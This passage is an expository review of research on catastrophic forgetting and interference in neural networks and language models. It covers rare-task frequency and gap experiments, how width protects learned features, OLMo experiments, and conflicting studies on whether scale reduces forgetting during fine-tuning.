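To separate the effect of the gap from that of the frequency, Huang and colleagues withheld one rare task for $G$ steps and then put all its missed examples into a single batch. With $G=1280$, the task made up about 0.06% of all examples, which meant roughly 400 of the 512 examples in the batch where it appeared. They tested gaps from 64 to 1,280 steps and widths from 32 to 256 hidden units.

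In the plotted case, with a gap of 1,280 steps between appearances of the rare task, each appearance briefly strengthened the task's trace in the hidden layer of a narrow network, but the trace had almost vanished by the next appearance. Wide networks kept enough of the trace to build on each time. Longer gaps reduced how much of the task networks of every width had learned by the end of training, and the decline was much steeper in narrow networks. The common tasks were hardly affected.

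The optimizer may explain part of the effect of the gap. In ordinary gradient descent with small steps, one update 1,280 times as large moves the weights about as far as 1,280 separate updates. But Huang and colleagues trained these networks with AdamW, which divides each weight's update by the recent size of its gradients, and they also capped large gradients. The network may therefore have learned less from one concentrated batch than it would have from the same examples spread out, even before any forgetting. The comparison between widths at the same gap is less open to this objection.

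### Where width and depth enter

We can translate the mixture into the terms of a deep linear network with one hidden layer. Each task's output matrix learns only from that task's examples, so the frequency acts as an input variance:

| Deep linear network | Task mixture |
|---|---|
| correlation strength $s$ | $\pi\sqrt c$ |
| input variance $\lambda$ | $\pi$ |
| final mode strength $s/\lambda$ | $\sqrt c$ |
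| twice the error that a learned mode removes, $s^2/\lambda$ | utility $\pi c$ |

Utility thus corresponds to the error that a mode removes, not its correlation strength. As with correlated inputs, the two can rank features differently, so a network with one hidden unit and small, balanced starting weights may learn a frequent feature first and later replace it with a rarer one that has higher utility. This reversal cannot occur in the paper's equations, which assume that the output matrices are always optimal.

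Formulas for deep linear networks usually assume enough hidden units for every mode, so width has no effect on the final map, while depth changes the timing of learning. The task mixture has more features than hidden units, so width determines which features the network keeps. Adding linear layers of the same width would change how long learning takes but not which $N$ features give the lowest error. Baldi and Hornik's 1989 result that a narrow hidden layer keeps the best modes it has room for explains which features are kept. Huang and colleagues add task frequencies and show what happens between appearances of a rare task.

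The protection that width gives also depends on the task setup. Here, different tasks have no overlapping features, and each task has its own output matrix, so no task sets a target for another's outputs. If two tasks require different outputs for the same input through the same output weights, no network can fit both, however wide it is.

### Rare tasks in language models

Huang and colleagues then trained OLMo models, whose code and data are public, in five sizes from 4 million to 4 billion parameters. The models read up to 210 billion tokens of ordinary text in about 50,000 steps. The researchers inserted short sequences from two artificial tasks into this text. They picked 100 tokens at random and assigned each a hidden number from 0 to 99. In one task, the model had to tell which of two tokens had the larger number. In the other, it had to add the two numbers and give the last two digits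 of the sum as a token. Each task had 10,000 possible pairs, and the researchers kept half of them for testing, so a model could pass only by working out the order or arithmetic.

The tasks appeared at frequencies ranging from about a thousand examples per batch to one example every ten batches. Larger models learned the comparison task at lower frequencies than smaller ones. When a batch contained 10 to 100 examples, models of all sizes had about the same task loss at the same loss on ordinary text. With one example per batch, the smaller models fell behind one after another, and their task loss levelled off at different values. Only larger models that saw the addition task often enough learned to solve new sums.

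In the linear theory with separate inputs and outputs, a rarer item takes proportionally longer to learn but reaches the same final strength. The language models also learned frequent tasks earlier, but when a task was rarer than some threshold, the small models stopped improving on it for the rest of the run. Relative to the difficulty of the task, these runs were much shorter than the million-step simulations, so the small models might eventually have learned it with more training.

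The gap between insertions mattered here too. The researchers inserted N examples every N batches, with N set to 1, 10, 20, 50 or 100, so the average was always one per batch. Short gaps made almost no difference, while longer ones left a higher task loss. When 100 examples arrived every 100 batches, larger models retained more of what they had learned from them.

Huang and colleagues measured interference in the first-layer neurons that mattered most for the comparison task by comparing the gradient from ordinary text with the direction that would improve the task. The cosine of the angle between them was $0.10\pm0.09$ in the 20-million-parameter model and $0.00008\pm0.02$ in the 1-billion-parameter model. On batches that contained the task, the cosine for the whole batch was $0.04\pm0.04$ in the 300-million-parameter model and $0.08\pm0.02$ in the 1-billion-parameter model, so the larger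 model's updates carried a clearer task signal.

The cosines are weaker evidence of forgetting than the loss curves. Their positive average means that ordinary text pushed the small model slightly towards the task on average, so any harm must come from the large fluctuations. Random directions are also closer to perpendicular in larger spaces. The 1-billion-parameter model has 2,048 hidden dimensions, compared with 192 in the 20-million-parameter model. That difference alone would shrink random cosines about threefold if both measurements used the same number of neurons. Width may reduce interference in this way, but the effect on the loss also depends on the size of the gradients.

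Most of these comparisons varied only width, and the paper does not test larger models or models trained for unusually long. It also suggests including more examples of the rare task as a remedy that takes fewer resources than using a larger model.

### Has scale made interference a smaller problem?

Andrew Lampinen, a coauthor of the paper, uses its results in *What are the real problems of continual learning?* (2026), where he argues that scale and pretraining have made interference much less serious than early research suggested. Developers train language models in stages on very different data, from web text to conversations to tasks with rewards. He reasons that this would not work if each stage erased what the model had learned in earlier ones. He cites findings that wider networks have sparser gradients that are closer to perpendicular between tasks, that pretrained models forget less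 than models trained from scratch, and that this advantage grows with scale. Old knowledge often survives in the hidden layers even when performance drops, so retraining the output layer can recover it. Lampinen does not consider interference solved, but he sees a larger shortcoming in how well models use old knowledge to learn new things.

The success of training in stages shows that developers can keep interference tolerable. It doesn't show how much scale contributes, because developers also mix data between stages and penalize large changes in a model's outputs. The OLMo experiment also differs from fine-tuning, because its rare tasks kept coming back. Fine-tuning on new data may never return to an old skill, and in that case slower forgetting helps less.

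*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) supports the argument but also shows a limit to it. Among models with the same loss after pretraining, larger ones forgot less during fine-tuning. But a model with 6 million parameters, trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, could improve in Spanish only by getting worse in English, even with a penalty that protected its old outputs. A model trained on 20 tokens per parameter improved without that loss. The important factor is spare capacity, which depends on size relative to how much the model has already learned. Some small commercial models are trained on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter. In these experiments, replay reduced forgetting far more than size did, and replaying text the model had generated itself worked as well as replaying the original data.

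Pretraining can also increase forgetting. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) reports that longer pretraining makes models more sensitive to changes in their weights, so updates of the same size erase more. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) disputes that limited capacity is the main cause. It attributes the effect to the falling learning rate in pretraining, which leaves the model at a sharper point on the error surface. Similarly, in deep linear networks, the sharpest modes respond fastest to new data. The remedy could be a larger model or a different learning-rate schedule, depending on which explanation is correct.

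The most direct evidence against a general benefit of scale comes from models that companies use. In *CapTrack*, Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned seven models with 4 to 80 billion parameters on legal and medical data and found no consistent relation between size and forgetting. An 80-billion-parameter model trained on legal data gained 0.4% on a standard knowledge test but lost 16.4% in other languages. In the Llama family, the average loss in other languages reached 29.4%. Smaller models forgot more for a few abilities, such as mathematics and citing sources. The study also counts changes in style, such as shorter answers, as forgetting, although the new data may teach these directly. That objection does not apply to the losses in other languages.

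*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reports that larger models forgot less when training for reasoning used little data, but no single factor explained the results when it used a lot. The amount of new training may therefore confound comparisons of model size and partly explain why their results conflict.

Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, examined this confound by training the Pythia models, a series of language models of different sizes, on Korean text. After 40 million tokens, the largest models seemed to have forgotten little, but they had also read far fewer new tokens per parameter. In runs that continued to 160 million tokens, the loss on old text rose from 0.24 to 0.31 nats (a unit of prediction error per token) above its original level in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and from 0.04 to 0.08 in the 12-billion-parameter model,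 so forgetting was partly delayed. Size may still give some protection, because the 1.4-billion-parameter model's loss had already risen by 0.47 nats after 40 million tokens. However, that model trained at a learning rate ten times higher than the 12-billion-parameter model, so the comparison cannot settle how much size contributes.

Much of the forgetting in these experiments came from a mechanism that the linear theory partly anticipates. At every position in the new text, training raises the probability of the correct token and lowers that of all others. Tokens that never occur in the new data therefore have a target probability of zero, much like a mode whose input pattern keeps appearing although the new outputs do not depend on it. The gradients for these tokens are tiny but always point the same way. The Adam optimizer, on which AdamW is based, rescales such gradients into steps of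 nearly full size. The argument that common tasks stop disturbing the weights once their gradients are weak can therefore fail under Adam if those gradients keep pointing the same way. When Han and colleagues changed one optimizer parameter to suppress these steps in the output layer, forgetting fell by 39% to 68% in the seven settings where training was stable, and the models learned the new language about as well as before.
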